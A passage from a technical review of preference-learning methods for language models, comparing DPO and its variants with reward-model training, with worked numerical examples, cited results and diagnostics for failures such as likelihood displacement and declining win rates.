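| Reference | 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 2.00 |
| DPO, mostly A against B | 0.40 | 0.32, 0.47, 0.21 | 1.90 |
| DPO, equal counts | −0.43 | 0.31, 0.21, 0.48 | 2.17 |
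| Best policy in the class | −1.00 | 0.25, 0.09, 0.66 | 2.42 |

With the lopsided data, DPO makes the best response the least likely one and earns less than the untrained reference. Neither noise nor poor optimisation causes this, and a larger sample with the same proportions would give the same result. IPO's squared loss also moves in the wrong direction, to $\theta = 0.10$. For DPO, the sign of $\theta$ flips once $n_{AB} > 2n_{BC} + 1.65n_{AC}$, where $n_{XY}$ is the number of comparisons of X with Y. Here that threshold is about 18 comparisons of A with B.

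The uniform reference covers every policy with a coefficient of at most 3, so Gopalan and colleagues conclude that global coverage is not enough for DPO to reach the optimum. This is true for arbitrary counts, but the earlier guarantee also assumed that both responses in a pair are drawn independently from the reference. That would make the three counts equal here, and DPO would then move towards C. I read the example mainly as a warning about curated data, where the developer chooses which comparisons to keep.

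### AuxDPO

The proposed repair starts from what the two-stage method would do with a perfect reward model. In the example, a small change in $\theta$ moves probability between B and C and leaves A's almost unchanged. If B and C both gained an extra point of reward, the best small change would therefore be the same. In general, an offset $\delta$ added to the rewards has no effect on the best small step if

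$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\delta(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = 0,$$

with the gradient taken at the reference.

AuxDPO adds an offset of this kind to each response's implicit reward inside the sigmoid and fits the offsets along with the policy. In the example, the condition forces B and C to share one offset. Their true rewards relative to A are 1 and 2, so an offset of 1.5 leaves −0.5 for B and 0.5 for C. The policy's implicit rewards match these values exactly at $\theta = -0.5$. All three win rates then fit perfectly, so the comparison counts no longer affect the result. The policy scores 2.20, below the best available 2.42, because the argument holds only for small steps, and so for large $\beta$.

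In practice, the method uses two offsets per training pair and enforces the condition with a penalty. The theory covers all possible responses, which far outnumber the parameters, but a training set usually contains far fewer responses than an 8-billion-parameter model has parameters. The gradients of those responses are therefore probably linearly independent, in which case only offsets of zero satisfy the condition exactly. The implementation for large models enforces the condition loosely, one batch at a time, and adds a small term that rewards non-zero offsets. It isn't clear how much of the method's success the geometry explains.

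Gopalan and colleagues trained three models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and checked how often each gave the better of two responses a higher probability. AuxDPO beat DPO in all twelve comparisons. The differences were largest when the models were trained on UltraFeedback and tested on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. On that test, DPO raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by 14% relative to the starting model, and AuxDPO raised it by 32%. For Qwen3 0.6B, DPO lowered accuracy by 8% and AuxDPO raised it by 18%. AuxDPO also had a clear advantage when only the last layer or a small adapter was trainable, as one would expect if the limits of the policy class were the problem. AuxDPO reserved about three times as much memory as DPO on most of the GPUs.

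### Restricted policies and restricted rewards

The two-stage method uses a class of reward models and a class of policies, and either may be too small. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under exact optimisation, both methods return the same policy if the reward models express exactly the implicit rewards of the policy class. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when these two sets of rewards differ.

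They use two good responses, each with a reward of 1, and one bad response with a reward of 0. The reference is uniform and generates the pairs. A restricted policy can raise one good response's logit only by lowering the other's by the same amount, while the bad response's stays fixed. A restricted reward model has the same limitation. At $\beta = 0.1$, the regularised objective comes out as follows:

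| Restricted class | DPO | Two-stage method |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Policy only | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Reward model only | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| Both, in the same way | 0.67 | 0.67 |

A value of 0.67 means that the policy is still the same as the reference. Judges split evenly between the two good responses and prefer each to the bad one equally often. Favouring one good response improves the fit on the pair that compares it with the bad response but worsens the fit on the other good-bad pair, so the restricted fit favours neither. A reinforcement learner with the true reward can give one good response almost every time, and it doesn't matter which.

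Gopalan and colleagues object that this example relies on a degenerate, symmetric reward. But if the good responses have rewards of 1 and 1.1 instead of equal rewards, the restricted DPO policy still gives the bad response 31% of the time, down from 33%.

Sampling from the current policy during training helps in some of these cases. With rewards of 12, 12 and 0, Shi and colleagues find numerically that online DPO stops at the same poor policy as offline DPO, even with a sampling rule designed for it. Online DPO does better than offline DPO with rewards of 24, 12 and 0, $\beta = 1$ and a limit on how far the policy can move. The offline policy gives the best response 59% of the time. It stops there because raising the probability of the best response pushes the second-best below the worst, which contradicts the comparisons between those two. Under online sampling, these comparisons become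 rarer as the best response becomes more common, so the probability of the best response rises to its limit of 87%.

An experiment on GPT-2 Large also tested these cases, using a public harmlessness classifier as the true reward. The two-stage method did better than DPO when half of the policy's blocks were frozen, and DPO did better when most of the reward model was frozen. The first comparison favors the two-stage method, because that method was given the true reward instead of one learned from comparisons.

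### How much data each method needs

*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* compares the methods for rewards that are linear in $d_R$ features and policies that are log-linear in $d_P$ features. If the classes contain the truth, the minimax rates (the best guarantees possible in the worst case) are of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}} \;\text{ for the two-stage method}, \qquad \frac{d_P}{\beta n} \;\text{ for DPO}.$$

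The paper measures plain expected reward, so both methods also lose some reward to the KL penalty. The two-stage method can avoid this loss by setting $\beta$ to zero in its second stage. DPO can't, because its own error grows as $\beta$ shrinks. With 1,000 features and 100,000 comparisons, both rates are 0.1 at $\beta = 0.1$, but DPO's rises to 1 at $\beta = 0.01$. DPO's best $\beta$ is of order $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, which makes its rate $\sqrt{d_P/n}$. At that $\beta$, the method with fewer features to estimate has the smaller rate.

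At a fixed $\beta$, DPO appears better from the formulas once $n$ is large, since $1/n$ falls faster than $1/\sqrt n$. I doubt this advantage is real, because Zhao, Ye and colleagues also obtained the $1/n$ rate for the regularised objective with a separately fitted reward, as described earlier.

When the true reward is not linear, the two-stage bound gains a constant term equal to twice the reward model's approximation error, which more data cannot remove. The paper argues that DPO can shrink the corresponding term by lowering $\beta$, but this depends on the policy class containing the regularised optimum. In the example with two good responses and a restricted policy, DPO's expected reward remains a third below the best at every $\beta$.

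Shi and colleagues find a gap even when the reward class contains the true reward, the policy class contains the optimal policy, and both classes have the same number of parameters. Their reward depends on only $k$ of the $d$ features of the first token, plus a simple term for the second token. A reward model can learn this reward directly. A policy generates the first token before the second, so its log-ratio for the first token must include the value of what may follow. That value depends on both the reward and the reference policy's probabilities, so the log-ratio generally depends on all $d$ features. A reward model fitted with a penalty that favours few features has a squared error of order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$, while DPO's is at least of order $d/n$.

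With $d = 10{,}000$, $k = 10$ and 100,000 comparisons, these bounds are 0.03 and 0.1, ignoring constants. Beyond about a million comparisons, they no longer show a difference between the methods. The theorem shows that reward models trained with such a penalty can have an advantage, but developers rarely use one, so ordinary reward models may not have it. A small experiment by Shi and colleagues also suggests an advantage. With 1,000 to 9,000 training comparisons, separate reward models predicted preferences better than DPO's implicit rewards as the data became scarcer.

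### Are rewards easier to learn than policies?

Swamy and colleagues ask why the two-stage method has usually done better than DPO in practice, even though fitting a reward model can only lose information from the comparisons and sampling from the policy can't add any. They argue that for many tasks, checking an answer is simpler than producing one. A simple checker takes fewer comparisons to learn, and reinforcement learning then searches only the policies that are optimal for some simple checker. DPO searches the whole policy class, including policies that fit the comparisons just as well but aren't optimal for any simple checker.

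Swamy and colleagues tested rival explanations by training Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. They used the DPO loss for both the offline and the online method, which ruled out the choice of optimiser as a cause. The results counted against three explanations, each taken alone: that online methods stay closer to the reference, that sampling from the policy makes optimisation easier, and that reward models can use a wider range of data. They present the checking hypothesis as the one with the least evidence against it. Shi and colleagues cite the same experiments as a sign that a policy needs a larger network than a reward model does.

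*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows that an implicit reward model can learn to recognise good answers without learning to generate them. Earlier work had found that implicit rewards rank unseen responses less accurately than explicit reward models do, and one suggested reason was that implicit reward models had to learn both. But multiplying the reference policy's probability of every correct answer by $e^{\delta/\beta}$ and rescaling gives a policy whose implicit reward is exactly $\delta$ higher for every correct answer than for every incorrect one. With $\delta = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$ the factor is 148, so a model that used to solve a problem once in a million attempts now solves it at most about once in 6,700.

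They confirmed this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every vertex once and return to the start. After a 1-billion-parameter model was trained on valid and invalid routes, its implicit reward distinguished them 99.3% of the time on new graphs, compared with 98.0% for an explicit reward model, but the model never generated a valid route. This does not refute the hypothesis of Swamy and colleagues, which is about how many comparisons it takes to find a good policy. A model that ranks routes well but can't produce one is not a good policy for this task.

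Razin and colleagues instead blame the implicit reward's dependence on wording. An explicit reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole response, so training that raises one answer's score tends to raise the scores of answers with similar representations. An implicit reward is a sum over the particular tokens in the response. Suppose the model opens an answer with "yes" with probability 0.4 and with "sure" with probability 0.1. If training raises "yes" to 0.6 and the other openings shrink in proportion, "sure" falls to 0.067, and an equally good answer that opens with "sure" loses $0.41\beta$ of implicit reward.

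In experiments with six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters trained on UltraFeedback, explicit reward models were more robust than implicit rewards when the test responses were paraphrased or translated. Implicit rewards did as well or better on mathematics and code, which differ from the training data in subject. Their weakness is therefore specific to changes in wording, but it matters for DPO because a policy can word the same good answer in many ways, and the data contain only one or two of them.

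### The best case for each method

DPO has no intermediate model that could discard information. It works best when the whole policy is trainable, comparisons are plentiful and the available reward model is poor. Shi and colleagues think this helps to explain why DPO beat PPO in the original DPO paper, where the reward model was a GPT-2 Large trained for three epochs.

The two-stage method works best when comparisons are scarce, the judges' criterion is simple, and the policy is small or mostly frozen. An accurate reward model then generalises further than the implicit rewards would, and reinforcement learning finds the best policy in the class. This situation seems to me more typical for a large laboratory that pays for human labels and can train a reward model as large as its policy. Someone fine-tuning an open model on a public dataset is usually further from these conditions, unless the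 fine-tuning uses a small adapter.

### When no reward explains the labels

Everything above assumes that some reward generates the labels through the Bradley-Terry model. Swamy and colleagues make this assumption for most of their analysis, but note that it is not reasonable when the data combine labels from many annotators. Suppose three equally large groups of annotators rank three responses from best to worst. The first group always ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Each annotator is consistent, but in the pooled data A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time.

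The projection result still applies, because its proof depends only on the true win rates, not on how they arose. With a fully flexible policy, the loss is lowest when each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. If judges compare all three pairs equally often, every response wins half its comparisons, so all the implicit rewards are equal and the policy stays at the reference. The expected loss is then 0.693, while predicting the true win rates would give 0.637.

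If comparisons of A with B are ten times as common as the others, A gets the highest implicit reward, followed by C and then B. The fit predicts that A beats C 57% of the time, although A actually wins 33% of the time. Starting from a uniform reference at $\beta = 1$, the policy now answers A 43% of the time, even though the annotators' preferences haven't changed. If a different pair were the common one, a different response would rank first.

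Pooling comparisons from different users can rank answers wrongly even when the pooled preferences contain no cycle. Suppose 80% of users prefer a brief answer to a detailed one by a reward of 1, and the other 20% prefer the detailed answer by 8. The brief answer wins 58% of comparisons, so the fitted difference is 0.34 in its favour. But the average difference over users is 0.8 in favour of the detailed answer. The loss doesn't reveal this error, because a single pair can always be fitted exactly.

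### What doubly robust estimation recovers

Without a reward, the developer needs another definition of a good policy. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses the total preference, $p(\pi)$, which is the probability that a response from the policy is preferred to one from the reference. It is defined for any pattern of preferences, including cyclic ones.

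There are two obvious ways to estimate it from old comparisons. One is to train a preference model $\hat g$ that predicts how often one response beats another, and apply it to new responses. The other is to reweight the recorded results by how much more likely the policy is than the reference to produce each response. The first fails if the preference model is wrong. The second fails if the developer is mistaken about the policy that generated the data, as can easily happen with public datasets. The doubly robust estimator combines them. For a pair $y_1, y_2$, with $z = 1$ if $y_1$ won and 0 otherwise, it averages

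$$\frac12\sum_{a=1}^{2}\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat g(y,y_a)\big] \;+\; \frac12\left(\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}-\frac{\pi(y_2)}{\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\right)\big(z-\hat g(y_1,y_2)\big).$$

The second term uses the preference model's mistakes on the recorded pairs to correct the first.

In the original running example, where the reference gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a policy that always answers C has a total preference of 0.76. If the preference model predicts 50% for every pair, the first term is 0.50. With the correct reference probabilities, the second term averages 0.26, which brings the estimate to the correct 0.76. If the developer also mistakes the reference's probability of C for 0.4, the second term is half as large and the estimate averages 0.63. With a correct preference model, the second term averages zero, so the estimate is right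 on average even with the mistake about the reference.

Xu and colleagues train a policy to maximise this estimate minus a KL penalty, and call the method DRPO. Their bound on its shortfall in total preference holds without the Bradley-Terry model. Besides terms for $\beta$ and the sample size, the bound contains the product of the errors in the preference model and the reference, so two errors of 10% contribute about 1%. When the Bradley-Terry model does hold, they derive bounds on expected reward that include the whole error in the reward model for PPO and the whole error in the reference for DPO. The DPO bound may be pessimistic, because a fully flexible policy fitted with the wrong reference still recovers the true reward differences, and the mistake affects the policy less as $\beta$ gets smaller.

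The DRPO paper tested its estimator on generated film reviews, over 500 simulations. The error was large only when the preference model and the reference model were both wrong. The paper also trained models on Reddit summaries and Anthropic's dialogue data, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. DRPO clearly beat DPO and PPO on the summaries, where the reference model probably didn't match the source of the data. On dialogue, DRPO did best with a general preference model. With a Bradley-Terry model, it won 57% of comparisons with PPO and was about level with DPO.

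DRPO's weak point is the probability ratio, which the theory requires to stay below a fixed limit. Long responses easily exceed that limit, so the implementation clips the ratio. Clipping keeps the estimate stable but weakens the correction where the policy has moved furthest, so the result there again depends mostly on the preference model. DRPO also needs that model and fresh samples during training, so it loses much of DPO's simplicity.

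Total preference also differs from reward as a goal. It depends on how many users prefer a response, not how strongly, so it still favours the brief answer that 80% of users slightly prefer. It also depends on the policy it is measured against. With the three groups of annotators and the same reference, always answering C has the highest total preference, at 53%, but a policy that always answers B would beat it two times in three. Methods based on game theory instead look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In this example, that policy gives each of the three responses equally often.

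## Recognising a fit that has gone wrong

A developer rarely knows in advance which assumption of the guarantee a training run will break, but can usually find signs of it in the training logs if they record more than the loss. The most useful additions are separate log-probabilities for the chosen and rejected responses, the KL divergence from the reference, and the win rate at several checkpoints.

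### The chosen response becomes less likely

In the worked pair from earlier, the chosen response starts at a log-probability of −45 and the rejected one at −48. Healthy training moved them to −42 and −50. Suppose training moves them to −48 and −56 instead. The log-ratios are now −3 and −8, which still differ by 5, so at $\beta = 0.1$ the loss is again 0.474. But the chosen response is 20 times less likely than before training.

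A chosen response can become less likely even when the fit is sound, because the optimal policy also lowers the probability of a chosen response if its reward is below the prompt's value. In the running example, B's probability falls from 0.30 to 0.29 although B beats A 73% of the time.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, give another reason to expect the chosen responses to become less likely during training. Developers often fine-tune the reference on the chosen responses first. If the reference then reproduces the distribution of those responses, the average log-ratio of policy to reference probability on them is −KL(reference ‖ policy), which cannot be positive. In the paper's experiments, quality improved at first as the chosen responses became less likely, and declined only later.

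When training lowers the probability of the preferred response, the harm depends on which responses gain that probability. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi et al., 2024) calls this fall likelihood displacement and studies it in three models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, trained on a single prompt with one-word answers. The preferred word's probability fell by between 0.21 and 0.96 in every run. When Llama 3 8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of that probability went to other spellings of "yes", which is harmless. When OLMo 1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and the opposite answer, "Yes", became more likely.

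The loss can fall while the preferred response becomes less likely, as a small example shows. The model computes each token's logit as the inner product of a vector for the text so far (the hidden embedding) and a vector for the token (its unembedding). Let the unembeddings be (−1, 1) for "No", (−2, 0) for "Never" and (1, 1) for "Yes". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden embedding in the direction of their difference, which is (1, 1). A step of (1, 1) raises the logit of "Yes" by 2, leaves that of "No" unchanged and lowers that of "Never" by 2. Starting probabilities of 0.85 for "No", 0.10 for "Never" and 0.05 for "Yes" become 0.69, 0.01 and 0.30. After a second such step, the probability of "Yes" is 0.76. The loss falls at each step because the gap between the logits of "No" and "Never" keeps growing.

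#### Predicting which pairs cause it

For longer responses, the analysis by Razin and colleagues leads to a score for each pair, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES):

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \lVert H_w\rVert^2,$$

where $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the hidden embeddings over the positions of the chosen and the rejected response. A high score means that the model represents the two responses similarly. The derivation treats the hidden embeddings as free parameters and sets some coefficients to 1, so the score needed an experimental test.

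In one experiment, researchers sorted the pairs in UltraFeedback by score, took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking, and trained a model on each group. The chosen responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores, and became more likely in the lowest groups. Neither the edit distance between the two responses nor the similarity of their last embeddings predicted the change. Computing the score takes a single pass over the data. The score tends to be higher when the rejected response is longer, so a developer who filters by it should use the length-normalised version.

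The most worrying result in "Unintentional Unalignment: Likelihood Displacement in Direct Preference Optimization" is that training models to prefer refusals made them refuse unsafe prompts less often. Each model generated two responses to each unsafe prompt, and refusals were marked as preferable. The models already refused most of the time, so in over 70% of pairs both responses were refusals, and a separate reward model picked the better one. DPO on these pairs lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, which measure how similar the model's hidden embeddings of the two responses are, prevented the fall. Adding a supervised term on the chosen responses also prevented it, but raised refusal rates less.

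The experiment is a hard case because its pairs compared one refusal with another and hardly ever compared a refusal with a compliant answer. In ordinary chat training, the displaced probability may well go to equally good answers. That is less likely in mathematics, where few answers are correct. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists several studies in which DPO made models worse at mathematics and reasoning, and the method it proposes handles pairs with small margins separately.

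#### Rejected responses that were already unlikely

Ren and Sutherland described another cause, the squeezing effect. A gradient step that lowers the log-probability of one token also raises the logits of all the others, each in proportion to its current probability. Suppose four possible next tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.14 and 0.01, and training pushes down the last one. A step of size 1 changes them to 0.69, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.002. The first token gains nine percentage points, of which less than one comes from the last token and the rest from the middle two.

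The matching terms from the chosen response cancel this effect only where the chosen and rejected responses share a prefix. After the two responses diverge, a chosen response that uses tokens in the middle of the distribution loses probability along with the rest.

This explains why old comparisons from another model cause more trouble than fresh ones. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) argues that rejected responses sampled from the current policy are already fairly likely, so pushing them down squeezes the distribution less. For old data, it proposes adding the rejected responses to supervised fine-tuning, so that they are more likely when DPO begins. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take images as well as text, finds that this squeezing occurs with easy rejected responses, where the loss on the pair is already small but the push on the rejected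 response remains too large.

#### Confirming it and choosing a remedy

The first check is to plot the log-ratios of chosen and rejected responses separately. *ACPO* (2026) did this for a vision-language model trained with DPO and found that the implicit reward of the chosen responses rose, then declined to about +2, while that of the rejected responses fell to −25. The reward starts at zero, so at +2 the chosen responses were still more likely than before training. If the chosen responses' log-ratio is negative, the developer should sample from the policy and read what has replaced them.

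An early fall in the probability of a chosen response is unlikely to reverse by itself. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on summaries of Reddit posts for four epochs. Of the chosen responses that became less likely in the first epoch, 99.63% became even less likely in each of the next three.

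They also show why the loss permits this. The loss has the same formula whether it is derived with a KL penalty on every response or only on those in the data. Under the second penalty, each response in the data ends with at most $1/e$, or 37%, of its reference probability if some response outside the data has at least as high a reward. This is because the penalty's generating function is $t\log t$, where $t$ is the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference's, and it is lowest at $t = 1/e$.

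SquaredPO, an alternative to DPO, uses $\tfrac12(\log t)^2$, which is lowest at $t = 1$. This replaces $\log t$ in the loss with $(\log t)/t$. If the chosen response stays at its reference probability, the rejected one has to become only 3.8 times less likely to bring the loss to 0.474 at $\beta = 0.1$, compared with 148 times under DPO. The chosen responses still became less likely on average, but by much less, and only 4.21% of those that fell in the first epoch kept falling. But $(\log t)/t$ peaks at $t = e$, so the loss doesn't reward making any whole response more than 2.7 times as likely as under the reference model, which is a tight limit for a model that still has much to learn.

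Other proposals change the optimiser or add a term to the loss. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces squeezing to directions in which the loss curves steeply, and uses an optimiser that avoids them. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) trained with a supervised term and saw little decline in the chosen responses, but did not include a comparison run without that term. It also cites a comparison by Li (2026) in which none of 20 DPO variants beat the original after correcting for multiple tests.

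Removing the push on rejected responses entirely would probably go too far. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) finds that late in training this push affects behaviour outside the training distribution, and suggests it may help DPO generalise better than supervised fine-tuning. Filtering out pairs whose two responses are nearly identical seems the best first step, because it addresses a known cause and leaves the loss unchanged.

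### Quality peaks and then declines

The developer can see the second symptom only by measuring quality during training. The win rate rises as the policy moves away from the reference, peaks and then falls, sometimes below its starting level.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, first measured this pattern carefully for the two-stage method. They used a "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained a second reward model on its labels, and optimised against the second. The gold score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the curve had the form

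$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})},$$

with constants $a$ and $b$ that depend on the size of the reward model and its dataset.

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, so it was not obvious that the same would happen. Rafailov and colleagues tested this by training Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of $\beta$ and the DPO, IPO and SLiC losses. SLiC uses the hinge loss $\max(0, 1-u)$, where $u$ is the difference in implicit rewards. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

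All three losses produced the hump. With a small $\beta$, most runs of the largest model reached their best win rate within the first quarter of an epoch, before the model had seen any pair twice. The 1B model drifted furthest from the reference, and its win rate began to fall almost at once. IPO stayed closer to the reference, and with the 6.9B model it showed little or no decline. Penalising length did not remove the hump, so longer answers alone do not explain it.

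The formula from Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the good fit is not evidence for a particular mechanism. The curve is still useful for judging how much of the gain over $d = 0$ an overshoot loses. A policy with twice the KL divergence of the best one keeps 92% of that gain, and one with four times the divergence keeps 61%. The whole gain is gone at about 7.4 times. These figures hold for any $a$ and $b$.

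Those experiments used small models from 2023. Pipano and colleagues found the same decline in Llama 3 8B Instruct at $\beta = 0.01$. The win rates are against the model before preference training, on 512 posts:

| Epochs | DPO | χPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% ± 1.0 | 51.2% ± 0.8 | 50.8% ± 0.7 |
| 2 | 45.0% ± 1.1 | 48.9% ± 1.1 | 50.6% ± 1.1 |
| 4 | 34.7% ± 1.3 | 48.3% ± 1.1 | 51.0% ± 0.7 |

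SquaredPO was the most stable, but it never clearly improved on the starting model either. It may have been stable partly because it lets the policy change so little. The experiment mainly confirms that the problem still occurs with a larger and better model when $\beta$ is small and training is long.

#### Two kinds of decline

If the held-out loss rises while the training loss falls, the policy is memorising labels, as may have happened in the T5 experiment. Fewer passes over the data or a loss with a finite target should help.

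If the win rate falls while the held-out loss is still falling, this points to poor coverage and rules out overfitting to the labels. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, observed this in a 2.8B Pythia model within a single epoch. The policy was still improving on the kind of response in the dataset, but its own generations were getting worse. Rafailov and colleagues reproduced the mechanism in a small artificial problem with three choices at each step and one recorded preference. Training with each of the three losses moved a substantial amount of probability to sequences absent from the data.

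In that case, more passes over the same pairs will not help. The developer can return to the best checkpoint, raise $\beta$, use one of the pessimistic losses, or collect comparisons of the policy's current responses. The first option requires no further training if the checkpoints are still available, so it helps to save several in the first epoch.

### Preference accuracy and generation quality disagree

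Developers often report how accurately a model predicts held-out preferences, but two different measures have similar names. Reward accuracy is the share of pairs in which the chosen response has the higher implicit reward. Ranking accuracy is the share in which the policy gives the chosen response the higher probability. They can differ because the reference model may strongly favour one of the two responses.

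#### Low accuracy, good generations

Chen and colleagues measured ranking accuracies below 60% on most common preference datasets for well-known chat models, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr 7B, even though users found these models helpful. On the AlpacaFarm validation set, four such models scored between 40% and 42%, or 53% to 54% after length normalisation.

Much of this is explained by how low the loss must be before the policy ranks a pair correctly. Let $c$ be the log-probability of the rejected response minus that of the chosen one, both under the reference model. The trained policy ranks the pair correctly only if the loss on it is at most $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. At $\beta = 0.1$, this is 0.47 for $c = 5$, 0.13 for $c = 20$ and 0.007 for $c = 50$. If the chosen response is 50 tokens longer than the rejected one, $c$ can easily be 50, since every extra token lowers the response's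 probability. Training normally stops long before the loss on such a pair reaches 0.007.

In one experiment, Pythia 2.8B was trained with DPO on Anthropic's dialogue data. When validation loss was lowest, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. It had mostly widened the margins on pairs that the reference model already ranked correctly.

Chen and colleagues calculate that, for the four chat models, the optimal policy would usually rank over 90% of the AlpacaFarm pairs correctly, far more than the models themselves do. That figure is probably too high, because it treats a few raters who happen to agree as almost certain evidence of a strong preference. Even so, the shortfall is large enough to show that these models are far from the minimum of the loss. Their answers aren't necessarily bad, though, since a long, excellent response can have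 a lower probability than a short, poor one simply because there are so many ways to word it.

#### High accuracy, poor generations

The opposite case is more dangerous because the usual metrics look good. Suppose the reference gives A and B probabilities of 0.495 each and C a probability of 0.01, with rewards of 0, 1 and −5 respectively. Both responses in every pair are sampled from the reference, and $\beta = 1$. Suppose also that a policy answers A 23% of the time, B 62% and C 15%.

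This policy's implicit rewards have the right difference between A and B but are wrong about every pair that includes C. Such pairs are rare, so the implicit rewards still rank the truly better response first in 96% of pairs of different responses. The policy's expected loss is 0.685, below the reference's 0.693. But its expected reward is −0.13, compared with 0.45 for the reference, and it wins only 48% of comparisons with the reference.

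This does not contradict the earlier bounds, because the policy's excess loss is still 0.059, not much below the reference's 0.068. A much smaller excess loss would rule out so large an error on C. But the bounds apply to the end of the path, and a fall in the loss before then need not improve the policy.

*Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) proves that DPO lacks win-rate correspondence, meaning that a lower loss does not guarantee a higher win rate. One reason is that the loss weights pairs by how often they appear in the data, not by how often the policy produces the responses. Sampling new pairs from the policy throughout training fixes this. But the loss still measures how well the policy predicts the judges' preferences, and a policy can become a better predictor without producing better responses.

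They go further and argue that a win rate, possibly after an increasing transformation of the preference probabilities, is the only sound evaluation that preference data alone can support. Their proof requires an evaluation to agree with the judges on any single pair and to average over prompts and responses, weighted by how often they occur. Accuracy on a fixed dataset fails the second requirement. The proof does not determine which opponent to use when computing the win rate.

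The experiments agree with the theory. In the runs by Rafailov and colleagues, neither reward accuracy nor training loss was strongly related to win rate. With IPO, accuracy and win rate were weakly related, but only because larger models did better on both. Chen and colleagues found that ranking accuracy and win rate rose together while the model's weights were close to their starting values, but that accuracy kept rising as win rate fell once the weights had moved further away.

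Accuracy is therefore a reasonable guide early in training but a poor one later. Zhang and Ranganath recommend choosing a checkpoint by its win rate on fresh samples. Accuracy is still useful for finding faults. If reward accuracy is low on the training pairs, the developer can check for swapped labels, a learning rate that is too small, or contradictory annotations. Gopalan and colleagues showed that a policy class that is too small can also reverse preferences.

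### Probabilities become distorted

Some applications need the model's probabilities themselves. For example, a language world model reads a description of a situation and an action and gives a probability for each possible outcome. A developer might train one by asking a judge which of two predicted outcomes is closer to what happened.

*Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that Bradley-Terry training can make an accurate model inaccurate. In the experiment, a simulated robot pushes a cube past an object that it should not touch. The researchers ran each push 80 times with different friction, delay and position errors to find the true frequencies of 12 outcomes. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model learned these frequencies well. On new layouts, its predicted probability of an accident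 was off by an average of 2.4 percentage points. The researchers then trained this model further on truthful comparisons with a Bradley-Terry loss.

The model moved 33 to 43 percentage points of probability to outcomes that occurred in none of the 80 variations. More comparisons did not help. The distribution that minimises the loss, calculated before training, already placed 38 points on such outcomes. With a different loss, which used the judge's exact rule, the model learned from the same comparisons without this shift.

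The cause is easier to see in a simpler case, where a cube stops on the left in half of the trials and on the right in the other half, but never in the middle. The judge favours whichever prediction is closer to the actual position. "Middle" loses to "left" when the cube stops on the left and beats it when the cube stops on the right, so each wins half the time. The other two pairings are also even. The Bradley-Terry fit therefore gives all three predictions the same score, and the model puts a third of its probability on the middle, where the cube never stops.

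The distortion did less practical harm in the experiment than its size suggests. The model's most likely outcome was still nearly always correct. With the old safety threshold, the model wrongly rejected about 13% of pushes, up from 1.7%, and lost an average of about 3% of the value of a successful push per decision. A new threshold removed this loss, but choosing one requires knowing the true frequencies. Without the four physically impossible outcomes, about 29 percentage points of probability were still misplaced, but the average loss fell below 1%.

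#### How far this applies to DPO

The loss in the experiment is the DPO loss with $\beta = 1$ and a constant reference. Shi and colleagues did not train with a real reference model or another $\beta$, so the figure of 33 to 43 points does not carry over to ordinary DPO. In the cube example, an accurate reference removes the problem. All three predictions win equally often, so their implicit rewards are equal and the policy stays at the reference.

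However, a reference does not always keep the probabilities accurate. Suppose the cube stops on the left 70% of the time and on the right 30%. If judges compare all three pairs equally often, "left" gets a fitted reward 1.15 higher than "right". With an accurate reference, the policy gives "right" a probability of only 12% at $\beta = 1$ and about four in a million at $\beta = 0.1$. If "right" is the accident, the model greatly underestimates its probability. Shi and colleagues list underestimation as untested, and this calculation gives a reason to test it.

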